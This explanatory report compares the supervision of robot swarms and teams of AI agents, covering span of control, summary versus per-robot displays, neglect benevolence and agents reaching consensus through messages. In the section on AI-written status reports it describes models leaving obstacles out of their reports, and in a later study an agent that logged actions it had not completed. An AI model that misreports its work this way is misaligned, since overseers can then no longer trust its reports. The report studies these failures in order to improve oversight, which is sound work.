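They found that each role held about as much responsibility as one person could handle. At Fort Campbell, one person filled each of the first four roles and eight or nine people provided field support. With 174 robots, that is about one person for every 13 or 14. AI agents don't need anyone to change their batteries, so the full headcount would be too pessimistic a guide. But someone still has to set goals, give orders and diagnose faults, which three people did in this team.

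The Fort Campbell results are also weak evidence of how a newcomer would do. Both commanders had spent years on the project and used the display for three to eight hours a week. They knew how the route planner behaved and could sometimes fix the software during a shift. Steinquest reports that the next step was to train a soldier to command the swarm.

The robots' tasks were also fairly uniform. Much of the work was scanning buildings. The robots came in several models with different cameras and equipment, but most could carry out most tactics, and the dispatcher could often substitute one for another. The Northrop Grumman team mostly took part in the first phase of the mission because its ground robots couldn't move accurately enough to enter buildings.

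The exercise did not establish a span of control, because neither team tested how many robots it could add before performance fell below a required level. It did show that experienced people with plenty of support can keep 100 or more robots busy on a survey.

### When the number of robots changes

A commander who gives orders to groups can ignore most individual robots most of the time. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had to keep track of every one. Across two online studies, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying in a flock. One drone vanished partway through, and participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones could change between clips, from 4 to 24.

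When the number fell by two, people generally rated their workload the same as or higher than when it had not changed. When it rose slightly, their ratings stayed level or fell. Neither small change clearly affected accuracy. With changes of eight or more, accuracy dropped after an increase and improved after a decrease, while the differences in workload ratings faded. Hunt and colleagues suggest that people still feel the earlier strain after a small reduction, whereas a large change prompts them to start afresh.

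The evidence for this explanation is thin. The two studies had 16 and 18 participants, the effects on workload were modest, and Hunt and colleagues rely on patterns in charts without reporting statistical tests. Several participants also said they felt relieved when the number dropped, although they could still have felt some strain.

Teams of AI agents also change size, for example when an orchestrator starts new agents or closes finished ones. A supervisor who has just stopped two of 20 agents might not feel much relief at first. But Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most monitoring of this kind, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems. A program can easily report that an agent has stopped running, so the supervisor doesn't need to watch for it.

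### Counting decisions instead of machines

The OFFSET results suggest that workload depends more on the number of separate tasks and decisions than on the number of machines. Older evidence is mixed. The 2018 survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* describes one experiment in which people reported more workload with more drones and another in which they gave about the same number of instructions regardless of swarm size. These results don't necessarily conflict, since adding drones may not always add decisions.

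One commander could supervise 100 robots in OFFSET because a single decision could set many of them working. This works only when many robots share a task, they can carry it out dependably, and few failures require a person. AI agents easily meet part of the first condition, because copies of the same model with the same tools are more interchangeable than drones with different cameras and batteries, and an orchestrator can assign work as the dispatcher did. Whether the agents share a task depends on what the supervisor wants done.

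Suppose 100 AI agents each make the same update to a different piece of software. The supervisor spends 10 minutes writing the instructions, automatic tests check the results, and five agents get stuck and need 10 minutes of help each, for a total of one hour. Now suppose the 100 agents have unrelated jobs, each of which takes 4 minutes to explain and 4 minutes to review. The supervisor then needs 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours. Long and colleagues describe a small example of this second kind of work, in which three coding sessions handle a feature, a bug and a set of tests.

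Even on the repetitive job, the number of agents matters if many of them fail. If 30 get stuck instead of five, the supervisor spends five hours on those alone, and doubling the number of agents doubles that time unless one fix works for several. Similarly, in the later stages of the OFFSET missions, the commanders moved from ordering surveys to rescuing individual robots.

Named tactics may also cover less of what AI agents do than of what the robots did. The Northrop Grumman team used only 13 tactics in the whole exercise, and could send out every available robot with nine orders. Taranta and colleagues explain that so few tactics were enough because the robots' abilities were limited, and that better robots would have needed more. AI agents can do a much wider range of work, so a short menu would leave out much of it. Supervisors can describe the rest in ordinary language, but they then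 have to work out each new order themselves, and preparing orders was one of the things that overloaded the OFFSET commanders.

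## Summary displays compared with displays of every robot

The commanders at Fort Campbell saw all the robots carrying out the same tactic as a single coloured group, and had to point at a robot to get its details. The designer of a display for a large group must decide how much detail to leave out. An individual display shows every member, while a summary display shows the state of the group as a whole, perhaps as a count, an average position or an outline on a map.

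A summary display spares the supervisor from watching hundreds of moving dots, but it may hide a single robot that is in trouble. Experiments with swarms have found advantages for both kinds of display, depending on the supervisor's task. These results are harder to apply to AI agents, because agents with different tasks may have nothing in common that a display could average.

### Helping 800 drones choose a site

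Roundtree, Cody and colleagues compared the two kinds of display in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (2020; journal version 2021), using a task modelled on honeybees looking for a new nest. One person helped four groups of 200 simulated drones search a city. Each group had to find the best site within 500 metres of its base, move the base there, then repeat the process from the new location.

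The drones could manage this without help:

1. Uncommitted drones explored, then returned to base to report where a site was and how good it was.
2. Drones that favoured a site tried to recruit others at the base, and went back now and then to reassess it.
3. Once 30% of a group (60 drones) favoured the same site, the group had a quorum and committed to it.
4. At 50% support (100 drones), the group moved.

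In the harder trials the best sites were further away, so a poorer site nearby could collect support first. The operator could correct this with three commands. "Investigate" made ten uncommitted drones favour a chosen site, and "abandon" made a group drop one. "Decide" sent a group to a site immediately, but only if the site already had 30% support. The operator also had to stop two groups from moving to the same place.

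The individual display drew all 800 drones on a map and coloured each one by what it was doing. The summary display drew each group as a rectangle with four quarters, one for each state a drone could be in, and each quarter brightened as more drones entered that state. Each site's icon showed the site's value in green and its support in blue. With either display, the operator could open small windows with exact numbers.

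Roundtree and colleagues analysed 12 decisions from each of 56 people, with 28 people using each display. They also ran the drones without an operator. They tested awareness by interrupting people with questions, such as which groups were investigating a site or whether support for it would fall.

| | Drones alone | Individual display | Summary display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best site, all decisions | 74–75% | 75% | 88% |
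| Chose the best site, easy decisions | 77% | 81% | 94% |
| Chose the best site, hard decisions | 62–64% | 66% | 81% |
| Average time per decision | 4.8 min | 4.3 min | 4.0 min |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | – | 65% | 90% |

People with the summary display chose the best site more often, decided about 20 seconds faster and knew much more about what was going on. Those with the individual display were hardly better than the drones alone at choosing the best site, although they decided about half a minute sooner.

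Other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. The two groups of participants were at different universities and used different software and monitors. The summary group also worked with an extra algorithm, which some of them used first, so they had more practice. A 25-point difference in awareness is probably too large for practice alone to explain, but how much the display contributed is uncertain.

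The success rates may also overstate how much the choice of display mattered. Sites were worth between 67 and 100 points, and the sites people chose averaged 92 with the summary display and 90 with the individual display, which was not a significant difference. Many of the choices counted as wrong must have been nearly as good as the best one.

The summary display had drawbacks too. People found it more mentally demanding than the individual display, and they relied heavily on the windows with exact numbers, since brightness shows only roughly how many drones are in each state. Two thirds of the awareness questions needed information from those windows. People with the individual display could get some of that information by watching streams of drones fly towards a site.

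The exact numbers could also confuse operators. When a base moved, a few drones sometimes got left behind and kept visiting a site the group had abandoned. The window then showed a little support for that site, which may be why some operators kept repeating the "abandon" command. Roundtree and colleagues suggest showing zero support as soon as the operator gives the command. That would match what operators expect, but it would hide the drones left behind.

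Later work improved the summary display without going back to showing individual drones. In *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations*, Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams (2024) used the same kind of task and found that adding predictive progress bars improved the team's performance.

### Which tasks favour which display

A follow-up, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), added results from the same 56 people using a second algorithm. With this algorithm, the drones found and assessed sites but could not reach agreement, so the operator had to build support for a site and make the final choice. People chose the best site 93% of the time with the summary display and 75% of the time with the individual display.

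They concluded that "no single combination" of algorithm and display was best. With the summary display, the second algorithm raised success from 88% to 93%, but each decision took about 80 seconds longer. Everyone used the second algorithm last, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The individual display left the screen less cluttered, and people using it gave fewer "abandon" and "decide" commands. But people using the summary display still had higher success and awareness with both algorithms, so these findings are weak evidence against summaries.

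Roundtree and colleagues' original conclusion that the summary display let people with different abilities perform about equally well also seems less secure after the follow-up. They had based it partly on the finding that heavier computer users did slightly better only with the individual display. With the second algorithm, heavier computer users also did slightly better with the summary display on hard decisions. All these correlations were weak.

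An earlier experiment, *Analysis of Human-Swarm Visualizations* (2018), is better evidence that individual displays can work better than summary displays. According to the literature review in Roundtree and colleagues' first paper, summary displays did worse in that experiment when people had to send a swarm to a place or keep it away from one. The same review lists other studies in which summary displays did as well as individual displays or better, for example when the amount of data the robots could send varied.

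Summaries also worked well when people predicted where a swarm was heading. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) found in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* that people predicted as accurately from the swarm's average position and an ellipse around it as from full information on every robot. People predicted less accurately with two displays that showed only a few selected robots.

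The results are probably mixed because the tasks depend on different information. Choosing a site depends on how many drones support it, not which ones. Steering around an obstacle depends on where individual robots are, because a robot at the edge of the swarm may fall outside the ellipse on the screen and hit the obstacle even when the ellipse clears it.

Rescuing robots also requires knowing where they are. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 people guided 20 simulated robots past hazards using a display that showed every robot. Working robots were dark blue, disabled ones light blue and trapped ones yellow, and people could free a trapped robot by swiping near it. In about 94% of the tasks, more than half of the robots were still working at the end.

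The study did not test a summary display, so it cannot show that individual displays are better for this job. But an operator who was told only that three robots were trapped would not have known where to swipe. The operator could see each robot but could not select one, because it is hard to tap a single robot in a crowd. Instead, a swipe pushed every robot within a certain distance.

Designers can also offer both levels. *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019) describes an augmented reality interface in which the user sets a goal and the swarm assigns robots to it. The user can also select individual robots to reassign them or replace any that have failed. This design suits a swarm that needs little supervision, as long as something prompts the user to check individual robots when one fails.

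### Why a swarm can be summarised

Many facts about a swarm have a meaningful total or average:

- **Position.** Add up the robots' coordinates and divide by the number of robots. Three robots at 2, 4 and 6 metres along a corridor have their centre at 4 metres.
- **Heading.** Treat each robot's heading as an arrow of length 1, add the arrows and divide by the number of robots. The direction of the result is the group's overall heading, and its length shows how well the robots agree. It is 1 if they all face the same way, and 0 if their headings cancel out.
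- **Votes.** Count the robots that support each option.

This works because the robots' data is in the same units and the robots are largely interchangeable. A drone's vote for a site counts the same whichever drone casts it. Votes are especially well suited to a summary because the drones' own rule uses the total. If the operator knows that 55 drones favour a site, knowing which 55 would not help predict when the group will reach its quorum of 60.

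Averages can mislead even in a swarm. If half the robots pass a building on the left and half on the right, their average position may be inside the building, where there are no robots. An average position is most useful while the robots stay together, which flocking rules are meant to ensure.

### What a display could show for AI agents

AI agents with different tasks have no shared map, and no rule keeps them close to an average. Suppose one agent has built 80% of a website feature and another is looking for a bug. The second agent might find the bug in a minute or in a day, so its progress can't be sensibly expressed as a percentage and combined with the 80%.

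The problem is much smaller when agents all do the same job, such as making the same update to many programs. The number of programs that pass their tests is then a good summary, much like the number of drones that support a site. When agents do different jobs, a display could use several other measures, but each leaves something out.

| Measure | What the supervisor learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
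| Task dependency graph | Which tasks will have to wait if one fails | Errors in work that looks finished |
| Stage of work | How many tasks have reached planning, testing or review | An agent that makes a mistake and carries on to the next stage |
| Pending decisions | Which agents are waiting for an answer | Choices that agents made without asking |
| Cost | How much money or computing time each agent has used | Whether the work is any good |
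| Test results | Which checks the work passed or failed | Faults that the tests do not cover |

Cost is the easiest of these to add up, because a dollar is worth the same whichever agent spends it. But a high total could come from a difficult task or from an agent repeating the same failed step, and a supervisor can't tell which from the total alone.

Counting tasks by stage looks more like the drone display, which had a quarter for each of four states. But two agents in the "testing" stage may have little in common, unlike two drones in the "favouring" state, which were in much the same position. One agent could be running a spelling check and the other a week of trials on a payment system.

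Pending decisions matter most for planning the supervisor's time. A list of them would be more useful if it showed how long each question has been waiting and whether the agent has stopped or is continuing with a guess.

Test results and a dependency graph probably work best together for finding serious problems, because the tests show what has failed and the graph shows what else the failure will affect. An orchestrator that creates tasks as it goes along would have to keep the graph up to date. Developers also need to see which session is waiting for them, which is one purpose of dashboards such as ParallelPilot.

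### How "95% on track" can hide the failure that matters

Suppose 20 AI agents are preparing an online shop to switch to a new payment system overnight. Nineteen are on schedule with jobs such as rewriting help pages and translating emails, but the twentieth has failed to copy customers' unpaid orders into the new system. A summary display could accurately show that 95% of tasks are on track, and the supervisor might go ahead with the switch.

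Suppose a mistake in any of the 19 smaller jobs would cost $100 to fix, while losing the orders would cost $100,000. The total at stake is then $101,900, and the failed task accounts for about 98% of it. A display that weighted tasks by the cost of failure would show less than 2% of the project on track.

For the drones, 95% would have been a good result. If 190 of 200 favoured a site and the other ten got lost, the group would still be far above its quorum.

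Weighting tasks by importance would fix the problem in the example, but somebody would have to estimate the weights beforehand, and people often find out how important a task was only after it fails. A simpler rule is to summarise the successes and list every failure separately. With 20 agents, that adds one line to the display. With 1,000 agents and the same failure rate, it adds 50, so the display would need to start with the failures that hold up the most other work. Software that flags unusual behaviour could help find problems, though unusual behaviour is easier to define when the agents have similar jobs.

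### Status reports written by AI models

A list of failures includes only the failures that reach the display. Robot displays mostly rely on telemetry, which is data that a machine measures and sends automatically, such as its position or battery level. Telemetry can be late or wrong, or go missing as it did at Fort Campbell, but it isn't filtered by the machine's judgment of what is worth reporting.

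AI models often write the status reports for AI agents and have to decide what to include. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

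Omissions are a particular problem for summary displays because a supervisor can't tell from a summary whether an agent met no obstacle or failed to mention one. An orchestrator that summarises the other agents' summaries can make this worse by leaving out more. Suppose 20 agents each meet one obstacle and have a 90% chance of mentioning it, and the orchestrator passes on 90% of what they mention. On average, the supervisor would hear about roughly 16 of the 20 obstacles.

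Ordinary software can provide some information about AI agents that is closer to telemetry than the agents' own accounts are. It can check whether a file exists, record which tests ran and add up what an agent has spent. A display could keep these records separate from the agent's account, so that the supervisor knows which statements still need checking. The records cannot settle everything, because a program can confirm that a report exists but not that its conclusions are right.

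### How people use displays of an agent's activity

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how well people find an agent's mistakes, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent could use a web browser and run code. People followed its work through an interface called Magentic-UI, which showed a plan, a log of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Although each display covered one agent at a time, the designers faced the same choice between detail and summary.

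In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The results were wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

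The participant with the faulty pizza order missed the mistake because they relied on the agent's own report. The agent had logged adding three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two. A display that read the cart's contents directly would have revealed the mistake.

Participants complained that the full log was long and repetitive, and they liked having summaries when they came back to a task. The second study therefore tried three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand:

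- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order.
- A cited answer explained the result in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- A checklist set out what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited answer and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so some of this difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. The comments suggest that people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's method seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". This may also explain some of the difference, because a flowchart makes it easy to see that the agent visited the right website, but not that it misread the page.

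People were slower with the checklist, taking nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for each of the other two, and they went back to the full log more often. Some found it hard to judge the answer without seeing how the agent had reached it.

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the log and screenshots, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

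| | Original interface | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The new display might have a real effect on accuracy that the study had too few participants to detect. The rise in misplaced confidence was larger, though its size is also uncertain. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have made the results more similar across displays.

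The marks on the checklist may help explain the extra confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based them on the agent's log, so a requirement that the log wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. They suggest that these ticks may have reassured people. A checklist based on independent checks might do better, but the study did not test one.

Participants also wanted to know what the agent had not done, such as which sources it had skipped and what it had searched for without success. One praised the second study's checklist because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two displays gave an impression of confidence. A log of actions shows this poorly, because a source the agent never opened leaves no entry.

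Even with the new display, participants spent more than three and a half minutes on each answer. At that speed, checking the results of 20 agents once would take about 74 minutes. If half the results were wrong, as in the study, a supervisor as accurate as the participants would misjudge four or five of the 20.

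## Neglect benevolence, or when a swarm does better left alone

A supervisor also has to decide when to step in. The fan-out equations imply that it is better to return to a neglected robot early, but a swarm with neglect benevolence does better if it is left to settle before it gets a new command. Its robots need time after each command to resolve their disagreements, and another command during that time undoes some of their progress.

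If groups of AI agents had neglect benevolence, a supervisor could do harm by stepping in too soon. They would have it only if something makes a group of agents improve while nobody is attending to it.

### Steering 40 robots with a delay

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced the idea in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, using an experiment on delayed communication. They asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square and find 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at the same time, so a scattered swarm was of little use.

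The main command gave all the robots the same heading. Each robot misjudged its own orientation, with errors that apparently had a standard deviation of 80 degrees, so they set off in very different directions. Every two seconds, each robot then changed its heading to the average of its own and those of neighbours within 4 metres.

A second command kept the swarm in formation by pushing apart robots that were less than 1.5 metres from each other and pulling together those more than 3 metres apart. It did not run all the time, because while robots were adjusting their positions, their neighbours could not easily estimate their heading. The operator had to decide when to use it.

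Everyone searched under three conditions, in random order. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and updates took 10 seconds to come back, so people waited 20 seconds to see what a command had done. The third had the same delay, but the display also showed each robot's predicted position up to 20 seconds ahead.

| Average per person | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
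|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Heading commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |

Connectivity describes the network formed by robots that are within range of each other. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix. This value is zero when the swarm has split into separate groups and rises as the links between robots become denser.

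With the delay, people gave about a third fewer heading commands, because they waited to see the result of one before giving another. The swarm had longer to settle after each command and stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence.

This evidence is indirect, because people with the delay also found fewer targets. The delay made them wait, but it also left them steering by outdated information, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The predictive display corrected much of the problem of outdated information. People who had it gave almost as few commands as those with the delay alone, kept the swarm just as well connected, and found nearly as many targets as people with no delay. But if the extra connectivity helped much in this task, one would expect them to have found more targets than people with no delay, and they didn't. A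 direct test would keep the display up to date and lock the heading control for a set time after each command.

Some operators used the formation command after most heading commands, and their swarms were better connected but strayed further from the intended heading. Others used it rarely. Their robots agreed on a heading after 74% of commands but covered less ground in groups of at least six. Letting the headings settle therefore improved accuracy but reduced coverage, and the two groups of operators did not differ significantly in the number of targets found.

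### Why a new command sets the swarm back

To see how a swarm settles, suppose the operator orders a heading of 60 degrees. Four robots stand in a line, each in range only of the robots next to it, and their errors send them off at 0, 40, 80 and 120 degrees. In each round, every robot averages its own heading with its neighbours'. The first robot averages 0 and 40 and turns to 20. The second averages 0, 40 and 80 and stays at 40.

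| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| After one round | 20 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| After two rounds | 30 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 90 | 60 |

The spread takes eight rounds, or 16 seconds at the experiment's speed, to fall below 10 degrees. If the operator orders a new heading after four seconds, when the robots still disagree by 60 degrees, each robot misjudges the new heading too, and the spread may go back to 120 degrees. An operator who gives a command every few seconds may never see the robots agree.

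Meanwhile the robots are drifting apart. At half a metre per second, two neighbours whose headings differ by 40 degrees can separate by about a third of a metre every second. If they started 2 metres apart, they could be out of range in six seconds. The robots then take longer to settle, because those with fewer neighbours need more rounds to agree. If each robot could sense all the others, one round would be enough.

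Letting the robots settle removes disagreement, but not necessarily error. The four robots above settle at exactly 60 degrees only because their errors are symmetrical. If the same headings were arranged along the line as 0, 80, 120 and 40, the robots would settle at 68 degrees, because the middle robots each influence two neighbours and the end robots only one. If the original line broke in the middle, the robots within each pair would agree, but one pair would settle at 20 degrees and the other at 100, both 40 degrees off course.

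### Calculating the best moment

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, turned the idea into mathematics. They defined neglect benevolence formally, proved that it exists in a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to intervene. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, sets out the definition in slides. It needs four things:

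- a description of how the swarm moves when left alone;
- a measure of performance, such as the time it takes to reach a goal;
- one command that the operator wants to give;
- the states that count as reaching the goal.

A swarm state is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state leads to worse performance than waiting. A swarm exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

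According to Sycara, all stable linear time-invariant systems exhibit neglect benevolence. In a linear system, the rate of change is a weighted sum of the current state and the inputs. "Time-invariant" means that the weights stay the same, and "stable" means that the system comes to rest if nobody disturbs it. The result implies that waiting helps in some situations in every system of this kind, but not that it always helps.

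For example, suppose a group of robots is moving together along a corridor towards a point 10 metres away. They slow down as they approach, so that their speed in metres per second is always a tenth of the remaining distance in metres. Just after they set off, the operator decides they should stop 2 metres short of that point.

If the operator gives the new command at once, the robots have 8 metres to go. They immediately start slowing down for the nearer goal and take about 44 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of it. If they continue towards the old goal instead, they move faster and pass the new one after 16 seconds, so giving the command at that moment saves 28 seconds. If the operator waits 40 seconds, the robots overshoot the new goal and need 69 seconds in all.

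In this example the robots never disagree, and the best moment to intervene comes well before they have settled. The formal definition therefore covers any swarm that is already moving to a state from which the new goal is easier to reach, not only one whose robots are averaging their headings. The benefit also depends on how the robots move. If they could drive at full speed and brake hard, the operator would gain nothing by waiting.

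A swarm can sometimes meet a deadline only if the operator waits before giving a command. In one demonstration in Sycara's slides, robots change formation. A command at 10 seconds came too early, and the best time was 20.6 seconds. In another case, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them did when the command came later.

Calculating the best time to give a command requires an accurate model of how the swarm will move. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* describes the algorithm as complex because it must calculate, for each possible command time, how long the swarm would take to converge. The survey proposes a rougher guide based on the time since the last command, how well the swarm is holding together and how closely it is following the intended direction. Nobody has equations of motion for a team of AI agents,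 so their supervisor would need something like this rougher guide.

### Whether people can learn to wait

People can learn the timing to some extent. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, had people redirect a swarm that was changing from one shape to another, and compared their timing with the calculated best time. People came close to it with practice. Displays showing the quantities on which the robots were converging could improve performance, which makes sense because it is hard to see how far along a swarm is when it is halfway between two shapes.

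In *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, Li, Nam and colleagues report that people almost always intervened before the best time. A display that discourages early commands may therefore be more useful than one that only prompts the operator to act.

Li and colleagues tested software for a related problem. Twenty-one people planned routes for ten simulated robots by listing behaviours, such as gathering or flocking east, and how long each should last. Eleven of them had the option of entering only the durations and letting the software choose the best behaviours to fit. They used this option for 25% of their plans, and as a group their routes were not significantly shorter than those of the other ten. The software took up to eight seconds to answer and sometimes left the robots stuck behind an obstacle. It also left people to choose the timing, so the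 experiment offers little evidence about an aid that would tell them when to act.

Too much intervention can also stop a swarm from reaching a decision. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall had 36 people help 100 simulated robots choose the best of several sites, a task much like the one with 800 drones. People placed beacons to attract robots to a location. When they could place eight beacons at once, seven of 36 runs ended without a decision, compared with one of 36 when they could place only one.

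Even so, people did more good than harm. The swarm found the best site 34% of the time on its own, 61% with an operator who had one beacon and 69% with an operator who had eight. More influence was especially useful when the operator's map showed the wrong values for the sites, perhaps because people with several beacons explored more and checked whether the map was right.

Another group of operators had one beacon and software that limited how many robots the beacon could attract. Six of their 36 runs ended without a decision. Ashcraft and colleagues noticed that a swarm could get stuck between two sites of similar quality, and that these operators had too little influence to break the tie. Waiting longer would not have helped. The same software had produced the best results in trials with simulated operators, so tests of supervision that leave out real people can be misleading.

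### An agent working alone

The robots in the heading experiment improved because each kept correcting itself against its neighbours. An AI agent working alone has no neighbours to check against, so if one of its earlier results is wrong, it may build on the mistake.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, describe a coding agent that tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already inspected the code that contained it. They model such incidents like this:

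incident rate now = baseline rate + the remaining effects of past incidents

In a Hawkes process, each incident makes further incidents more likely, but this effect fades with time. Seismologists use this type of model for aftershocks.

Suppose each incident triggers 0.8 further incidents on average. One original mistake then leads to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5 incidents in total. If checking halves the number that each incident triggers to 0.4, the total falls to about 1.7, even though the agent makes as many original mistakes as before.

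Yan and colleagues looked for this pattern in two sets of records. The first covered coding sessions, and they tested on 78 of these, which contained 52 incidents. The second covered 9,017 decisions by agents with conflicting aims. In both, a model that took past incidents into account predicted new ones better than a model that did not. This is some evidence that incidents cluster, though the labels in the coding data were provisional. It is weaker evidence that one incident causes the next, because a difficult stretch of work could produce several unrelated mistakes close together.

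An experiment they cite tested the cause more directly. When researchers put mistakes into a language model's record of its earlier steps, its later steps became less accurate. But the tested versions that could reason before answering did not show this decline. Agents that run on reasoning models may therefore build on their mistakes less often than older agents did.

Yan and colleagues trained a program on a simulated project to work out when a person should take over from an AI. The program could leave the work to the AI or hand it to a person, who cost more but could check for incidents. When the AI started in charge, the program gave a person control 46% of the time. That share fell to about 1% when each incident had half as much effect on later ones, and rose to 74% when the effect was one and a half times as strong. Raising the cost of the person's time from a quarter below the standard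 figure to a quarter above it cut the share from 76% to 14%.

These results show how the best policy depends on the agent and on the supervisor's costs. They cannot prove that stepping in works, because the simulation assumes that checking makes incidents less likely to spread. It also assumes that the supervisor notices incidents promptly. If noticing takes longer, incidents can build up before anyone takes over, which strengthens the case for regular checks.

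Even a single agent is sometimes better left alone for a while. Suppose an agent is renaming a function that 50 files use. After 25 files, the program will not run and most of its tests fail, although the agent has done nothing wrong. A supervisor who tells it to fix the failing tests at that point may make it undo good work. This resembles the formal definition of neglect benevolence, since the same instruction does more harm halfway through than at the end. However, the program improves because the agent finishes a planned change and checks it against the tests, not because time passes. If the agent has misunderstood which function to rename, the supervisor will have more files to repair after waiting.

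### Agents that exchange messages

Groups of AI agents that message each other are more like the robots, because they can compare what they know and change their minds. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) studied how agents do this by showing each one a small piece of a hidden national flag and asking the group to identify the country. In the main version, one agent at a time told another its guess and sometimes its reason. Each agent remembered the last eight messages it had received.

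A group counted as having reached consensus if at least 85% of its agents named the same country, and as polarized if at least two countries were each named by 25% or more. The main tests of group size used copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Average accuracy was highest with 16 agents and lower in larger groups. In one run with the French flag, four agents had too little evidence to decide, while 16 correctly agreed on France. A group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has a white stripe next to a red one. In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, an article for NTT Research, the company where both researchers work, Shaw cautions that the best group size of 16 is specific to this task, model and way of communicating.

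The larger groups did not split for lack of time, because the maximum number of exchanges grew in proportion to the number of agents. Pavlova and Tanaka explain the split by dividing agents into three types. Some see a piece of the flag that clearly points to the right country and stick to that answer. Others see a misleading piece and stick to a wrong answer. The rest see an ambiguous piece and tend to copy other agents' answers.

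Suppose 15% of the pieces point clearly to France, 5% point misleadingly to Peru and 80% are ambiguous. The chance that at least one of *N* agents has a given type of piece is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*, where *a* is that type's share of the pieces.

| Agents | At least one sure of France | At least one sure of Peru |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 19% |
| 16 | 93% | 56% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 96% |

A group of four often has nobody with good evidence, and may agree on a wrong answer by chance. A group of 16 nearly always has someone who is sure of France. In almost half of cases it has nobody who is sure of Peru, so the agents who are sure of France can win everyone over. A group of 64 nearly always has agents who are sure of each answer. Neither side can convert the other, and each keeps winning over agents with ambiguous evidence. If those agents copy either side equally readily, the group will hover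 around three quarters for France and one quarter for Peru, however long the agents talk.

AI agents that exchange messages can settle into a stable state, but it may be no better than the one they started in. The robots' headings improved because errors to the left and right tended to cancel when the robots averaged them. Agents can't average two answers such as France and Peru, and a group that copies a mistaken guess makes the error more common. A robot swarm that has agreed on a heading is also ready for its next command, whereas agents that have agreed on an answer may only have stopped considering the alternatives. Pavlova and Tanaka argue that a split can be less dangerous than agreement on a wrong answer, since some agents still hold the right one.

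Many groups of AI agents do not talk among themselves. In the tensor network project, for example, each subagent had its own files and the orchestrator merged the results. Agents that never adjust to one another have no disagreements to resolve, so leaving them alone only gives them time to finish their work. Pavlova and Tanaka also tested a version of their game with a manager that read the agents' reports but saw no part of the flag. With the same agents reporting, managers running on GPT-5.4 were right 57% of the time and those running on GPT-4o about 48%. The result in such a group depends a great deal on how well the manager weighs the evidence.

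### Correcting a few agents

The Flag Game also shows that correcting one agent can improve the whole group's accuracy. In a game with eight agents and the German flag, Pavlova and Tanaka replaced one agent's piece of the flag with a much clearer one. In the run they show in detail, accuracy rose from 25% to 100%. They had chosen this agent beforehand by multiplying how much the clearer piece would improve its own guess by how quickly its messages could reach the others. Two other agents had started with the same evidence but were less well placed in the order of conversations.

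The same treatment worked less well in larger groups. Giving clearer pieces to one eighth of the agents improved accuracy by 40% on average with eight agents and by about 17% with 128. The researchers suggest that correcting individual agents may work best early on, while a group is still small. For later stages, they recommend looking at the group as a whole, including what evidence it has and how its members communicate.

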